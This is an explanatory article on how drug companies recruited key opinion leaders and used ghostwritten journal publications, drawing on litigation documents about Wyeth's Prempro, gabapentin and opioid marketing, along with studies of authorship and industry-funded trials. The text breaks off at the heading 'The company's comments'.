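# Key opinion leaders and ghostwritten publications in pharmaceutical marketing

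## What are key opinion leaders, ghostwriters and guest authors?

A key opinion leader is a doctor or researcher whom a drug company recruits because colleagues follow that person's judgment. The company may pay for advice, talks to other doctors or work on a clinical trial. It may also offer to list the person as an author of a scientific paper. In many documented cases, someone working for the company had already written the paper, a practice known as ghostwriting. Companies used ghostwriting to promote hormone therapy, antidepressants, painkillers and other drugs. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from internal documents that the companies had to hand over in lawsuits.

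The practice matters because doctors choose treatments partly on the strength of journal articles, and they judge an article partly by who signed it.

### The terms

Ghostwriting means writing a paper, or a substantial part of it, without being named as author or writer. A guest author is named as an author but did not do enough of the work to qualify. In surveys, researchers use the wider term "honorary author" for any named author who does not meet the authorship criteria, whether or not a company was involved in the paper.

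An invented example shows how these roles differ. A company that sells a migraine pill hires an agency, where a staff writer called Brown drafts a review of migraine treatments. The agency sends the draft to Professor Adams, a well-known neurologist whom the company already pays to lecture. Adams changes two sentences and signs on as an author. Adams also adds Professor Clark, who has never seen the draft, because the department customarily lists its head as an author. The review names Adams and Clark but does not mention Brown.

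Brown is the ghostwriter. Adams is a key opinion leader and a guest author. Clark has no dealings with the company and is only an honorary author, though in a survey Adams would count as one too. A colleague, Dr Diaz, also lectures for the company but writes her own papers, so she is only a key opinion leader. If the journal had printed a note thanking Brown for writing the draft and disclosing who paid, Brown would no longer be a ghostwriter, but Adams would still be a guest author.

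Usage in the literature is looser than this. Langdon-Neuner (2008), in *Medical Ghost-Writing*, traced how the meaning of "ghostwriting" changed. Authors used to get help with grammar and style from an editor, whereas the modern complaint is about a company-paid writer who produces the first draft. Some researchers also apply the term to unnamed statisticians and the people who wrote a trial's protocol, so estimates of how common ghostwriting is depend heavily on the definition used.

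Langdon-Neuner also defends medical writers. She says they collate results from large, multi-site trials, work faster than busy investigators, and tend to know the rules of publication better than doctors do. She was not neutral, since she edited the journal of the European Medical Writers Association and had worked for a drug manufacturer. But the World Association of Medical Editors holds a similar view: a medical writer can be a legitimate contributor if the paper describes the writer's role and affiliation.

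### Where the idea of an opinion leader came from

The idea of opinion leaders comes from research on voters. During the 1940 US presidential campaign, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues repeatedly interviewed a panel of people in Erie County, Ohio, to see what changed their minds. Radio and newspapers seemed to influence them less than expected. They mentioned conversations with other people more often, some of whom followed the campaign closely in the media. In *The People's Choice* (1944), the team suggested that ideas often pass from the media to opinion leaders, and from them to everyone else.

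Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld developed this "two-step flow of communication" in *Personal Influence* (1955), using interviews with about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, on shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. The leaders they found were fairly ordinary people from every social class, and a woman whom friends consulted about clothes had no particular standing on politics.

A drug company can apply the theory by persuading the few doctors whom other doctors consult. Katz later worked on a well-known study of how doctors adopted the antibiotic tetracycline. The opinion leaders Katz and Lazarsfeld described were people whom neighbours happened to consult, but a company chooses its key opinion leaders and often then helps to build their reputations.

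### Who qualifies as an author

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). The current text, ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, sets four conditions, and an author has to meet all of them:

1. a substantial contribution to conceiving or designing the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data;
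2. "drafting the work or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content";
3. final approval of the version that the journal will publish;
4. agreement to be accountable for the whole work, which includes making sure that somebody investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

People who meet fewer than four of the conditions belong in the acknowledgements. Raising money, providing general supervision of a research group or helping with the writing does not by itself make someone an author. The committee adds that everyone who meets the first condition should get the chance to meet the second and third. Otherwise a team could keep a colleague off the byline by not sending them the draft.

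In the migraine example, Adams and Clark plainly do not qualify as authors. Brown is a harder case, because Brown may have chosen the studies, interpreted them and written every paragraph, and still not qualify because somebody else gives final approval to the text. Some medical writers at Langdon-Neuner's workshops thought they met the first two of the three authorship conditions then in force, but were adamant that the third, final approval, ruled them out.

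A writer who produced nine-tenths of a paper can stay off the byline without anyone breaking the authorship criteria, while a professor who treated patients in the trial, commented on the company's draft and approved it can meet all four conditions. The criteria don't cover who wrote the first draft or who paid for it. The committee leaves those matters to acknowledgements and disclosure. It has kept revising the surrounding rules, and ICMJE (2026) lists a new section on authors' access to data.

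The committee also holds that the authors, not the journal's editors, must determine who meets the criteria. If they cannot agree, the institution where they did the work should investigate. An editor who receives the migraine review must therefore rely almost entirely on Adams's word.

### Who does what

Sergio Sismondo, who studies how drug companies produce and spread medical knowledge, describes a chain of specialised firms in *Power and Knowledge in Drug Marketing*, the opening chapter of his book *Ghost-Managed Medicine*. Contract research organisations run most of the trials that companies pay for, then hand over the data. Publication planners design the papers and choose the journals and the academics who will sign as authors. Companies control these steps largely out of readers' sight, which Sismondo calls ghost management. In his account, most of the resulting science is of reasonable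 quality and passes peer review at good journals, but he objects that a few companies with narrow interests decide which questions get attention and in what terms.

A drug company's marketing department is responsible for sales and the messages that support them. Its medical department employs physicians and scientists, who oversee studies, check materials for accuracy and answer doctors' questions. At Wyeth, the maker of the hormone therapy Prempro, the marketing department rather than the medical department called monthly meetings on publication strategy, according to *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (Fugh-Berman, 2010).

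A medical science liaison represents a drug company's medical department in the field and usually has a doctorate in medicine, pharmacy or a science. Liaisons identify the opinion leaders in a specialty, visit them, organise advisory boards and support studies that outside researchers propose. They report back on what those researchers think. They may also train the sales force, so their work is less separate from selling than the job title suggests.

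Medical communications companies do much of the writing and logistics. Their central service is publication planning, which means deciding in advance which papers about a drug will appear, with what messages, in which journals and under whose names. They draft manuscripts, recruit authors, prepare conference posters and help answer reviewers.

The academic supplies a name, a university affiliation and sometimes real work. In return, Langdon-Neuner points out, the academic gets more publications, which help with promotion, and a reputation as an opinion leader, which brings paid travel and speaking invitations. The journal arranges peer review, publishes the paper and can earn money from reprints, which are copies of the article that companies buy in bulk and give to doctors.

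### Trial reports and reviews

Publication planners separate primary from secondary publications. A primary publication reports the results of a clinical trial. Secondary publications come afterwards and include further analyses of the same data, reviews of the drug or its field, and commentaries.

The writer of a trial report can choose what to stress but has to work from a protocol and a set of results. The writer of a review or commentary has much more freedom, and can recommend a treatment for which no good trial exists. Fugh-Berman considers reviews crucial for companies that want to encourage unapproved uses or play down harms. Commentaries also appeal to companies because they offer clinical advice and are usually not peer reviewed.

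Ghostwriting harms trial reports and reviews in different ways. With a trial report, the main worry is that the named authors never saw the raw data, only tables that someone else compiled from it. A review is valued for its authors' judgment. Readers expect it to contain the analysis and conclusions of the people who signed it, as *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* (2010) notes, and a ghostwritten review does not. Guidelines that medical writers drew up for the industry in 2003 partly reflect this difference. They allowed writers to draft trial reports but described it as inappropriate for them to prepare first drafts of editorials and opinion pieces.

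### Why an article is worth more than an advertisement

Doctors recognise advertisements and discount them. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, argued in *Medical Journals Are an Extension of the Marketing Arm of Pharmaceutical Companies* (2005) that advertising is the least corrupting form of journals' dependence on drug companies, because everyone can see and criticise it. A randomised trial in a major journal carries the journal's stamp of approval, and readers treat it as some of the best evidence there is. Smith thought a favourable trial was worth thousands of pages of advertising to the company, which would sometimes spend more than a million dollars on reprints.

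The editor's figure of thousands of pages is rhetorical, not a measurement. Advertisements do sell drugs. *Advertising in Medical Journals* (Fugh-Berman, Alladin and Chow, 2006) cites a survey of 125 pharmaceutical marketers who ranked journal advertising level with visits from sales representatives as the most effective way to announce a new product or use. Articles also appear independent, which explains why a company might prefer to hide its writer's role. Readers are more sceptical of articles that declare industry involvement, so an honest acknowledgement makes the article less valuable to the company.

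Another reason is US law, which generally lets doctors prescribe a drug for uses that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved, known as off-label uses, but bars the company from promoting them. The FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025), guidance for companies, explains that it is illegal to put a drug on the market for an intended use that the agency has not approved. The agency can infer what a company intends from labels, advertising, and claims made by the company or anyone acting on its behalf. A company leaflet recommending a hormone pill against dementia would be evidence of intent, but an independent professor's article making the same recommendation would not, because the professor does not speak for the company. Fugh-Berman writes that articles in medical journals do not count as promotion, and she quotes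 an industry article that described them as a shelter from "often-stormy regulatory waters".

A ghostwritten article arguably doesn't qualify for that protection, since the hired writer makes the claims on the company's behalf. But the FDA would first have to find out who wrote it, and the byline names someone else.

Drugs still awaiting approval fall under a separate rule with a similar exception. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a sponsor may not represent an investigational drug as safe or effective "in a promotional context". The same paragraph exempts the exchange of scientific information, including the release of findings in scientific or lay media. FindLaw (2025) reproduces the same wording. Journal articles and conference talks are therefore among the few lawful ways to interest doctors in a drug before its launch.

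After publication the company can hand the article out. The FDA has published conditions for doing this with articles on unapproved uses since 2009. Under the 2025 version, the company should:

- use complete, unaltered articles from a peer-reviewed journal that an independent organisation runs;
- state that the FDA has not approved the use;
- identify any author or other contributor whom it was paying at the time, so far as it could reasonably know.

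If it does all this and meets the other conditions, including sound science, the FDA does not intend to treat the hand-out alone as evidence of a new intended use. The guidance is not binding, and as of March 2026 the FDA still listed it as not for current implementation, pending a decision by the Office of Management and Budget on its information-collection provisions.

The FDA justifies its leniency on the grounds that an independent publisher, whose business does not depend on sales of a specific drug, has had some editorial input. Reprint income makes that independence less certain. *Biomedical Research and Corporate Interests* (2008) puts the cost of a single reprint at up to $836,000, of which the journal might keep $450,000. A 2010 study cited in *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* (2022) found that reprints brought in 41% of the *Lancet*'s income but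 only 3% of the *BMJ*'s, and other leading journals declined to provide figures. Ghostwriting undermines the FDA's reasoning more directly, because the text may have come from the company even if the publisher is entirely independent.

### How the documents came out

Editors and peer reviewers can rarely recognise a ghostwritten paper from the manuscript. Langdon-Neuner writes that such papers have been exposed when an employee blew the whistle, an academic refused an invitation to be named as an author and talked about it, or a court ordered a company to produce its files.

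Court files have been especially revealing because plaintiffs' lawyers in US civil cases can demand a company's internal documents, which have included publication plans, drafts and invoices. Judges often keep such material under seal. More than 14,000 plaintiffs brought claims against Wyeth over breast cancer that developed while they were taking Prempro, and the journal *PLoS Medicine* and the *New York Times* persuaded the court to release some 1,500 documents from the litigation. The journal's editors put them online and described them in *Ghostwriting* (2009). Fugh-Berman, whose article is a detailed guide to the collection, had been a paid expert witness in the litigation, but anyone can check her reading against the originals.

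By 2012, lawsuits had also documented ghostwriting for the epilepsy drug gabapentin, the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), the antidepressants paroxetine and sertraline, and the diet-drug combination fen-phen, according to *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts* (2012). Material on five more drugs was still under seal. This record is lopsided, since it covers products that ended up in American courts, often after patients came to believe that a drug had injured them, and omits companies that never had to disclose their files.

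## How did drug companies choose academics and raise their standing?

The drug industry holds conferences on how to manage opinion leaders, and Sergio Sismondo attended some of them for his fieldwork. At one in Philadelphia, the organisers had invited an opinion leader to speak, whom Sismondo calls Dr Kessel in *Possession*, a chapter of *Ghost-Managed Medicine*. Kessel, a professor with more than five hundred publications, told the audience with apparent pride that over the past decade he had consulted for the maker of every drug developed for depression or bipolar disorder.

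Kessel had started in the 1980s with after-dinner talks, using slides that the companies gave him. He later sat on advisory boards and helped train other speakers. As his research career grew, he moved from presenting other people's data to presenting his own. By the time Sismondo heard him, so many companies wanted his help that he no longer depended much on any one of them. Internal files from lawsuits over gabapentin and opioids show how companies planned careers like this.

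### Paid speakers and researchers

Sismondo sorts opinion leaders into two groups. Physician opinion leaders give talks to other doctors, usually in their own region, from slides the company wrote. Researcher opinion leaders speak at scientific conferences, advise on trials and marketing, carry out studies and sign papers. Companies pay most physicians $500 to $1,000 for a talk, and researchers $2,500 or more for an important one.

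Physician speakers far outnumber researchers. A 2007 survey cited in *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals* suggested that 16% of US physicians, about 141,000 people, had taken money for speaking. In Australia, 42 companies disclosed that between 2011 and 2015 they ran an average of more than 600 events a week, nine in ten of which included food.

Physician speakers must talk well and have a place in the profession, but they don't need a reputation when they start. Researchers are useful mainly because their colleagues consider them independent. One consultant told a conference that credibility was the most important asset the managers had to work with. A company can therefore give a physician a script, but it has to court a researcher more carefully. Some people move from one group to the other, as Kessel did.

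### Finding the right people

Sales representatives nominate most physician speakers. They naturally think of their own customers, so the company often hires doctors who already prescribe the drug. A compliance expert assured Sismondo's conference that marketing and medical departments vet the names without any input from sales.

Companies can also use prescribing data to find people. The physician Michael Steinman and colleagues reviewed about 8,000 pages of court documents on gabapentin, then approved only for epilepsy (HealthDay, 2006). Company officials identified frequent prescribers of epilepsy drugs and sorted them by the dollar value of the prescriptions they might write. They also looked for influential doctors at major medical centres, whom they called "thought leaders" or "movers and shakers". For some of these doctors, the files listed requests or allocations of $10,250 to $158,250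 in fees and grants from 1993 to 1997.

To find researchers, a company can hire one of dozens of specialist firms, some of which advertise citation analysis and maps of social networks. It can also ask doctors whom they listen to. *Pharmaceutical industry use of key opinion leaders to market prescription opioids* (Gac, Tavares and colleagues, 2024) describes how Janssen, which made the fentanyl patch Duragesic, worked with an analytics firm in 2004 to survey 1,000 doctors who prescribed a lot of the drug. They named 886 national opinion leaders, relatively few of whom were mentioned more than once. That is odd if a few leaders sway everyone else, and it suggests that few doctors in the field already had a large following. The survey did give Janssen a long list of people to recruit.

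Janssen also wanted to know which of these people supported it. In a 2002 email, one of its medical science liaisons explained how to tell "Advocates" from "Neutrals" and "Opponents". Advocates dispelled "myths" about opioids in their teaching. Neutrals might consider themselves good friends of Janssen but never mentioned its drug in their talks. The liaison warned colleagues not to count "a sweetie who just isn't putting out for you" as an advocate. Cephalon, which sold another fentanyl product, sorted doctors into "good eggs" and "bad eggs". Gac and colleagues chose the 15 documents that described recruitment most fully from 503 released in an Oklahoma lawsuit, so these examples are not a representative sample of how companies behaved.

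The academic gains nothing at this stage and may not know that the company has a file. Kessel once accidentally saw a company's plan for him. It listed who would meet him, when, and what result the company expected, as well as what it would then invite him to do. He told the conference that he found this somewhat offensive and that he and his colleagues wanted to be partners, and the managers in the room responded by looking for a nicer word than "management".

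### Advisory boards

A drug company's first invitation to a researcher is often to join an advisory board, a small group of doctors whom the company pays to discuss a drug or its market. An industry writer whom Sismondo quotes called these boards the "first and most influential activity" in developing an opinion leader for a new product.

Sismondo concludes that companies care more about winning allies than collecting advice. One consultant described a company that ran the same advisory board every quarter, regionally and nationally, and left the minutes in a filing cabinet. Companies do sometimes want advice, though. In 2001 Janssen asked its advisory board on chronic pain whether to discuss Duragesic's potential for abuse, and the minutes record a "resounding and unanimous" no.

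The academic gets a fee, time with senior colleagues and sometimes a look at confidential data. The drug company decides which data to show. Nautilus' *The Pressures and Perks of Being a Thought Leader* points out that an advisory board can't give good advice if the data are incomplete or cherry-picked, and that a second-year faculty member needs some courage to contradict a department chair.

A board also works as an audition, because company staff can see who speaks well and who likes the drug. *CC360 Pearl*, career advice for new gastroenterologists, says that doctors who become experts on a subject may then be invited to join a speakers' bureau, and that medical science liaisons can help arrange the invitations.

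### Speaker training

In 2001 a Wyeth representative visited the psychiatrist Daniel Carlat and asked him to give talks about the antidepressant Effexor XR. Carlat would get $500 for a lunchtime talk, or $750 if he had to drive for an hour. Wyeth would also fly him to New York for training, put him up in a Midtown hotel for two nights and pay him another fee. Another psychiatrist told Sismondo's team that training took two or three full days and included meeting some of the people who had done the original research.

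A trained speaker joins the company's speaker bureau, its roster of doctors available for talks. Sales representatives book the room, invite the audience and order the food. In the US the speaker is not allowed to change the slides, since the FDA treats the talk as promotion and the company's lawyers check every word. Questions from the audience are harder to control. In a 2012 training deck quoted by Gac and colleagues, Janssen told speakers not to invite questions about unapproved uses. If somebody asked anyway, the speaker could answer from scientific knowledge, say the answer was a personal view, and return to the approved slides.

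The company gets a consistent message from someone the audience regards as a colleague. A Merck study estimated that doctor-led meetings brought almost twice the return of meetings led by sales representatives, but establishing how far such talks change prescribing requires better evidence than a company's own estimate. The speaker gets money, practice and an audience. One speaker said that "anything that, you know, puts you in front of people" can raise your professional status.

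Speakers may also be customers. A former sales representative wrote that the main target of these gatherings was the speaker, who might show gratitude by prescribing more. In a case against Insys, which sold a fentanyl spray, another former representative recalled the director of sales saying that the whole point of the speaker programme was to pay doctors to write prescriptions. The US Department of Justice accused Novartis of holding sham events, including a $9,750 dinner for three, and in 2017 Novartis had to hand over records of 79,200 events. These accusations and recollections come from the worst cases, and the pressure on speakers in ordinary programmes was milder. One former representative said that her company tracked prescriptions before and after a talk, and did not invite the speaker back if the talk had too little impact.

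### A role in a trial

A large drug trial needs many doctors to recruit patients and a few academics to lead it. Even the recruiting can serve marketing. In a gabapentin trial called STEPS, about 700 physicians enrolled an average of three patients each, for $300 a patient, and raised the dose until the seizures stopped or the dose reached twice the approved maximum. The trial had no control group. *When Drug Marketing Masqueraded as Scientific Study*, in Psychiatric News, quotes researchers who later studied the company's plans and found that several listed the trial itself, rather than its findings, as a marketing tool.

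Leading a trial is worth much more to an academic. In *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (2018), Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues examined 200 recent trials that companies had fully funded and surveyed the lead academic authors. *Shining a light on industry collaboration* (Rasmussen and Lundh, 2018) lists what these academics valued: large grants, papers in high-impact journals, and recognition from colleagues and their institution. According to Physician's Weekly (2018), 80 of the academics surveyed replied. Only 33% reported that academics had the final say on the design, but just 11% reported disagreements with the company and 4% a delay in publication.

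Rasmussen and Lundh also found that academics really did run some company-funded trials. In those trials, the academics controlled the database, did their own statistical analysis and were free to publish. An academic at the head of a trial is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of who is in charge.

A respected leader makes the company's trial more credible and is also the obvious choice to present the results and sign the paper.

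### Seeing the results first

A drug company usually holds the data from its own trials, so it can choose who sees the results first. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, described one such case in detail because it ended in insider trading. Sidney Gilman, a professor of neurology at the University of Michigan, had consulted for the drug companies Elan and Wyeth since 2003. According to the SEC's *Amended Complaint* of March 2013, he chaired the safety monitoring committee for a trial of bapineuzumab, an Alzheimer's drug. Elan paid him about $79,000 for advice on the drug in 2007 and 2008.

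Elan and Wyeth announced headline results in June 2008 and chose Gilman to present the full results at a conference on 29 July. On 15 July he flew to San Francisco on a private plane that Elan had arranged, for two days of meetings. Company staff briefed him on how well the drug had worked, and he commented on the slides for his talk. On 17 July an Elan officer emailed him an updated 24-page version, which contained the results and the two companies' interpretation of them.

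The SEC alleged that Gilman shared all this with a hedge fund manager, whose firm and its affiliates gained or saved about $275 million by trading on it. The companies hadn't wanted him to share it, and his contract required him to keep the results secret. A court entered judgment against Gilman in November 2012.

But the companies themselves prepared Gilman for the talk, which shows how early access to data can give someone authority. He could explain findings that most of his audience were seeing for the first time, while a sceptic in the hall would have had only the June announcement and the slides. He had also learned the results and the companies' interpretation of them at almost the same time. This did not necessarily make his talk wrong, but it meant that a paid consultant, briefed by company staff, gave the first detailed public account of the trial before outsiders could form their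 own view.

The academics who speak for a trial often haven't worked with the raw data either. In *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012) compared the protocols and published reports of 69 industry trials in the *Lancet*. In 40 (58%), the company or a contract research organisation analysed the data without involving any academic author. Academics analysed the data independently in two. In at least 40 trials the company could see data while the trial was running, and in 64 (93%) it had influence over publication, usually because its employees were co-authors.

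Readers could not always tell from the paper who had analysed the data. In four trials, the protocol assigned the analysis to the company or its contractor alone, but the paper described academics as doing or sharing it. The same researchers had found earlier that academic authors in this group of trials might have only limited access to the raw data, although all of them declared to the *Lancet* that they had full access.

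### Conference talks and first authorship

A drug company has good reason to give a conference talk and a paper's byline to the same person, because each makes the other more effective. In 2006 a Janssen product director told colleagues about an analysis of opinion leaders' influence. It had found that doctors who valued opinion leaders did so more because of events they had attended than because of articles they had read. These doctors also tended to read, or at least remember reading, articles by people they had heard speak.

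Publication planners look for such academics to sign as first author. A successful paper also brings the academic citations. Some firms that search for opinion leaders analyse citations, so a paper arranged by one company can help another find its first author.

Sismondo argues that drug companies create many of the opinion leaders they say they are looking for. He points to the tetracycline study that Pfizer paid for in the 1950s, which brought the idea of opinion leaders into the industry. When Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien reanalysed its data and accounted for advertising, they found no significant effect of doctors on one another. Companies had built their programmes on a weak finding, but Sismondo thinks they then made it true by giving doctors the training, platforms and audiences that made them influential.

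I find this easier to accept for local speakers than for professors.

Most local speakers have no particular following among the doctors they address until a company hires them. Kessel, however, had a long research record and might have become prominent without a company's help. Measuring how much the companies added to academics' standing would require comparing those they picked with equally promising colleagues they passed over, and neither the fieldwork nor the court files contain the data for that.

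### Who speaks for the most cited trials

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined the 600 clinical trials published since 2019 that were most cited by December 2022. Two people independently recorded each trial's funding, its authors' affiliations and who had analysed the data.

| | Share of the 600 trials |
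|---|---|
| Any industry funding | 68.2% |
| Industry funding only | 50.5% |
| At least one author with an industry affiliation | 59.0% |
| First author with an industry affiliation | 4.5% |
| Only industry analysts | 20.8% |
| Both industry and other analysts | 25.8% |

Companies helped pay for 409 of these 600 trials, but their employees were first author on only 27 of the 600, and so on under 7% of the trials with industry money. Company staff were much more common further down the author list and among the statisticians. In 37.3% of the trials funded only by industry, industry analysts alone handled the data.

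So the person who appears to speak for an influential trial is nearly always someone from outside the industry, even when a company paid for the trial and analysed it. The figures don't show whether that person led the work or was only listed as an author. They also don't cover consulting fees, since a professor who advises ten drug companies still has a university affiliation. Siena and colleagues note that there may be ghost authors they could not detect, and that 49 trials did not report who did the analysis.

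The difference between their 37.3% and the 58% that Lundh and colleagues found also doesn't show that things have improved, because Lundh and colleagues looked at a single journal, had the confidential protocols and counted contract research organisations together with the company.

Outsiders can rarely check the analysis themselves. When Siena and colleagues collected their data, other researchers could already access the trial data for only 16 of the 600 trials, including just one of the 303 funded solely by industry.

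### What Mallinckrodt paid for

Contracts show the system from the drug company's side. Mallinckrodt, a fairly small company, came to dominate the US market for prescription opioids, mostly with generic pills. Lawsuits put more than 1.4 million of its records into a public archive. For *Promoting opioids, a story about how to influence medical science and opinions*, Bernisson and Sismondo (2024) ran 17 keyword searches of the archive for agreements to produce or spread medical science. They found 3,862 documents and removed duplicates, alternative versions and irrelevant material, which left 876 contracts. They then coded these by activity.

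Mallinckrodt hired contract research organisations for its large trials, and individual researchers or small groups for more than 30 smaller ones. Three medical communications companies dominate the collection. Their work included drafting articles and conference abstracts, and one 2013 contract covered six abstracts without naming any authors. Mallinckrodt also made agreements with publishers, professional societies and many opinion leaders. Many of the messages supported two new extended-release opioids, which Mallinckrodt promoted as safer than ordinary pills.

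Speaker programmes made up few of the contracts but cost a lot. One agreement paid $677,110 for 175 talks in the last three months of 2011, or nearly $3,900 a talk. Seventy people came to a training event in Orlando that year, with their families. An organiser worried that it might clash with an advisory board in Tampa a few days later. A Mallinckrodt director replied that the board was for "national level" opinion leaders, so only the guest presenter would be at both. The company evidently kept its local speakers separate from its national experts, a division much like the one Sismondo describes.

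Its advisory boards varied a good deal. At a 2013 meeting in Dallas, pain specialists gave the organisers useful information and at least 12 rough ideas for articles. At a 2014 meeting in Orlando, the organisers mostly presented research opportunities and wrote down little of what the doctors said. At another Orlando meeting, seven physicians' assistants met at a showy seafood restaurant to discuss which of two Mallinckrodt painkillers suited which patients. All seven came from states where they could write prescriptions.

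Bernisson and Sismondo acknowledge that the records are incomplete. Most date from 2011 to 2014, and most of the contracts that the main communications companies originated are missing. The 876 are therefore a minimum, and can't reliably show how Mallinckrodt divided its spending. A contract also records what a company wanted to buy, which may differ from what it got. Some opinion leaders had several agreements with Mallinckrodt, though, which fits the idea that one engagement leads to another.

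### What opinion leaders say in their defence

Sismondo's research assistant, Zdenka Chloubova, interviewed fourteen opinion leaders to learn how they saw their role. Each had received more than $100,000 from drug companies in a single year. They defended themselves without being asked. Most played down the money or called it fair payment for time away from their patients. They described their talks as education that could help far more patients than they could see in a clinic. One argued that promotional talks are more honest than officially independent courses because the rules are stricter and the audience knows who is paying.

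Almost all of them insisted that they spoke only for drugs they believed in. "If I don't believe the data, I won't do it," one said. Several pointed out that they prescribed the same drugs to their own patients, and one had put both parents on many of them.

There is no good reason to think that most of the speakers were lying. But companies look for doctors who already like the drug, and sales representatives nominate their own customers, so you would expect speakers to sincerely believe in the drug and prescribe it whether or not it is any good. The speakers also learned much of what they knew about the data at the company's training sessions.

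What physician speakers believe also has little effect on what they tell the audience, because they all use the same slides. Other doctors seem to realise this. In a survey of 218 peer reviewers, reported in *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 88% thought that companies gave speakers their text and slides, and 79% thought that companies were selective about whom they invited back. Even among reviewers with financial ties to industry, 88% agreed that the talks matched the company's marketing message. These are opinions rather than observations of talks, but they match what the speakers said about their slides.

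Sismondo gives three replies. First, companies work hard to shape their opinion leaders' loyalties, and appearing to have integrity makes those people more useful. Second, it is hard to imagine that such large payments have no effect. Third, even a completely honest speaker passes on information that the company selected, to an audience that the company assembled. The third reply seems the strongest because it doesn't depend on guessing anyone's motives.

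The defence has some force, because a doctor who turns down a talk over weak data denies the company that doctor's support. The interviewees said they would do this, but nobody checked how often they had. A refusal also does the company little harm if it can ask somebody else, and Janssen's survey alone had produced 886 names.

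## How was a ghostwritten article made?

The professor named as author on a drug company's article often joined the project late. Between 1997 and 2003, DesignWrite, a medical communications company in Princeton, New Jersey, produced more than 50 peer-reviewed publications for Wyeth's hormone drugs. For many of them, DesignWrite and Wyeth had picked the subject, agreed on the message and drafted an outline before any academic joined. Files from the lawsuits over Prempro record this work in unusual detail, including the price and how many weeks each step should take.

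### How the files became public

Jim Szaller, a Cleveland lawyer for women suing Wyeth, found the ghostwriting documents among the files Wyeth had to hand over. He couldn't publish them because a confidentiality order let Wyeth keep secret anything it considered confidential.

*PLoS Medicine* and the *New York Times* therefore asked to intervene in the case only to argue against the secrecy. The journal's chief editor told the court that ghostwriting gives company research "a veneer of independence and credibility", according to PLOS's *Wyeth Ghostwriting Archive*. On 24 July 2009, Judge William Wilson in Little Rock, Arkansas, found no good cause for secrecy and ordered that the documents be released a week later. PLOS (2009) announced the ruling the same day.

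More documents became public in Florida, where the law forbids sealing those that may conceal a public hazard. Pfizer, which by then owned Wyeth, chose not to contest the release of up to 300,000 documents there, according to PLOS's *Further developments relating to Prempro and Wyeth documents* (2009). Callaway reported in *Questions over ghostwriting in drug industry* that many thousands of others were still under seal in September 2010.

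Fugh-Berman's 2010 article was the first academic analysis of the Arkansas documents. She was a paid expert witness for the plaintiffs but received no payment for the article. She relied on an unpublished manuscript by Szaller for some of her evidence that particular papers were ghostwritten, so the plaintiffs' side selected much of the evidence. The original documents are now online in the *Prempro Litigation Documents* collection of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) Industry Documents Library. The *PLoS Medicine* editors also cautioned in *Ghostwriting* that not every paper in the archive had a ghost author.

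### The plan and its messages

Premarin, a pill containing estrogens from horses, was approved in 1942 to treat hot flashes. Sales fell after 1975, when researchers linked estrogen to cancer of the womb lining. Adding a second hormone, a progestin, counteracted that risk, and in 1995 the FDA approved Prempro, which combined the two in one pill. Many doctors also believed that hormones protected women against heart disease. Their evidence came mainly from observational studies, which compare women who happen to take hormones with women who don't.

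In August 1996 DesignWrite sent Wyeth's product manager for hormone therapy, Jeff Solomon, a 50-page communications plan. A publication programme followed in May 1997. According to the Center for Health Journalism's *The Mittleman Files, Part 1* (2009), its three objectives were to make physicians more aware of the benefits of hormone therapy, weaken the association between estrogens and cancer, and blunt competition from raloxifene, an osteoporosis drug that Eli Lilly was about to launch.

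People involved in the programme described its purpose differently. According to Szaller, Solomon testified that Wyeth set the objectives and that the eventual goal was more prescriptions. Karen Mittleman, a physiologist who supervised DesignWrite's writers, testified in 2006 that she had no idea what the sales side did and that she worked on "purely scientific papers". Both may have been sincere, because a writer can report real studies in every article while the client chooses the subjects for their effect on sales.

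The choice of subjects mattered because Wyeth wanted to promote uses of hormone therapy for which it had little evidence. In 1997, DesignWrite described the therapy as "a drug in search of a disease". A slideshow on setting the scientific agenda included advice to the publications team to identify gaps in the data and fill them with review papers. A gap in the data is ordinarily a reason to run a trial or to hold off recommending the treatment, but DesignWrite produced reviews suggesting that hormones might help prevent Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, failing eyesight and wrinkles.

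### Outline and first draft

DesignWrite's 1996 plan included a typical timetable for a journal article, which Fugh-Berman (2009), in *Ghostwriting 101*, reproduced:

| Step | Who did it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | DesignWrite | 2 weeks |
| Review of the outline | Wyeth | 2 weeks |
| First draft | DesignWrite | 4–8 weeks |
| Review of the first draft | Wyeth | 2 weeks |
| Second draft | DesignWrite | 2–3 weeks |
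| Review of the second draft | The selected author | 2 weeks |
| Third draft | DesignWrite | 2 weeks |
| Help with submission to a journal | DesignWrite | 2 weeks |
| Replies to referees, resubmission | DesignWrite | 2 weeks |

The steps up to submission take 18 to 23 weeks in total. The author has two of those weeks, after Wyeth has reviewed the outline and the first draft.

In practice some academics saw the outline too. Kim Klausner, who managed the San Francisco archive, traced one review article through the files. According to Klausner's account in *DIDA*, DesignWrite hired a freelance writer, Stephen Gutkin, in August 2000 to write eight to ten pages on whether healthy blood-vessel linings could influence the effect of hormone therapy on the heart. DesignWrite paid him for the outline on 12 September. A document dated 27 September recorded that the firm had approached Professor Kwang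 Kon Koh to be the author, but he "needs to be confirmed".

On 13 October an editor at DesignWrite sent Gutkin instructions for revising the manuscript. The editor said the main message was that women should start estrogen early to keep their blood vessels healthy, and that Gutkin could cut anything that didn't support it. A review that leaves out evidence for that reason is not a fair summary of the field, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

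### The company's comments

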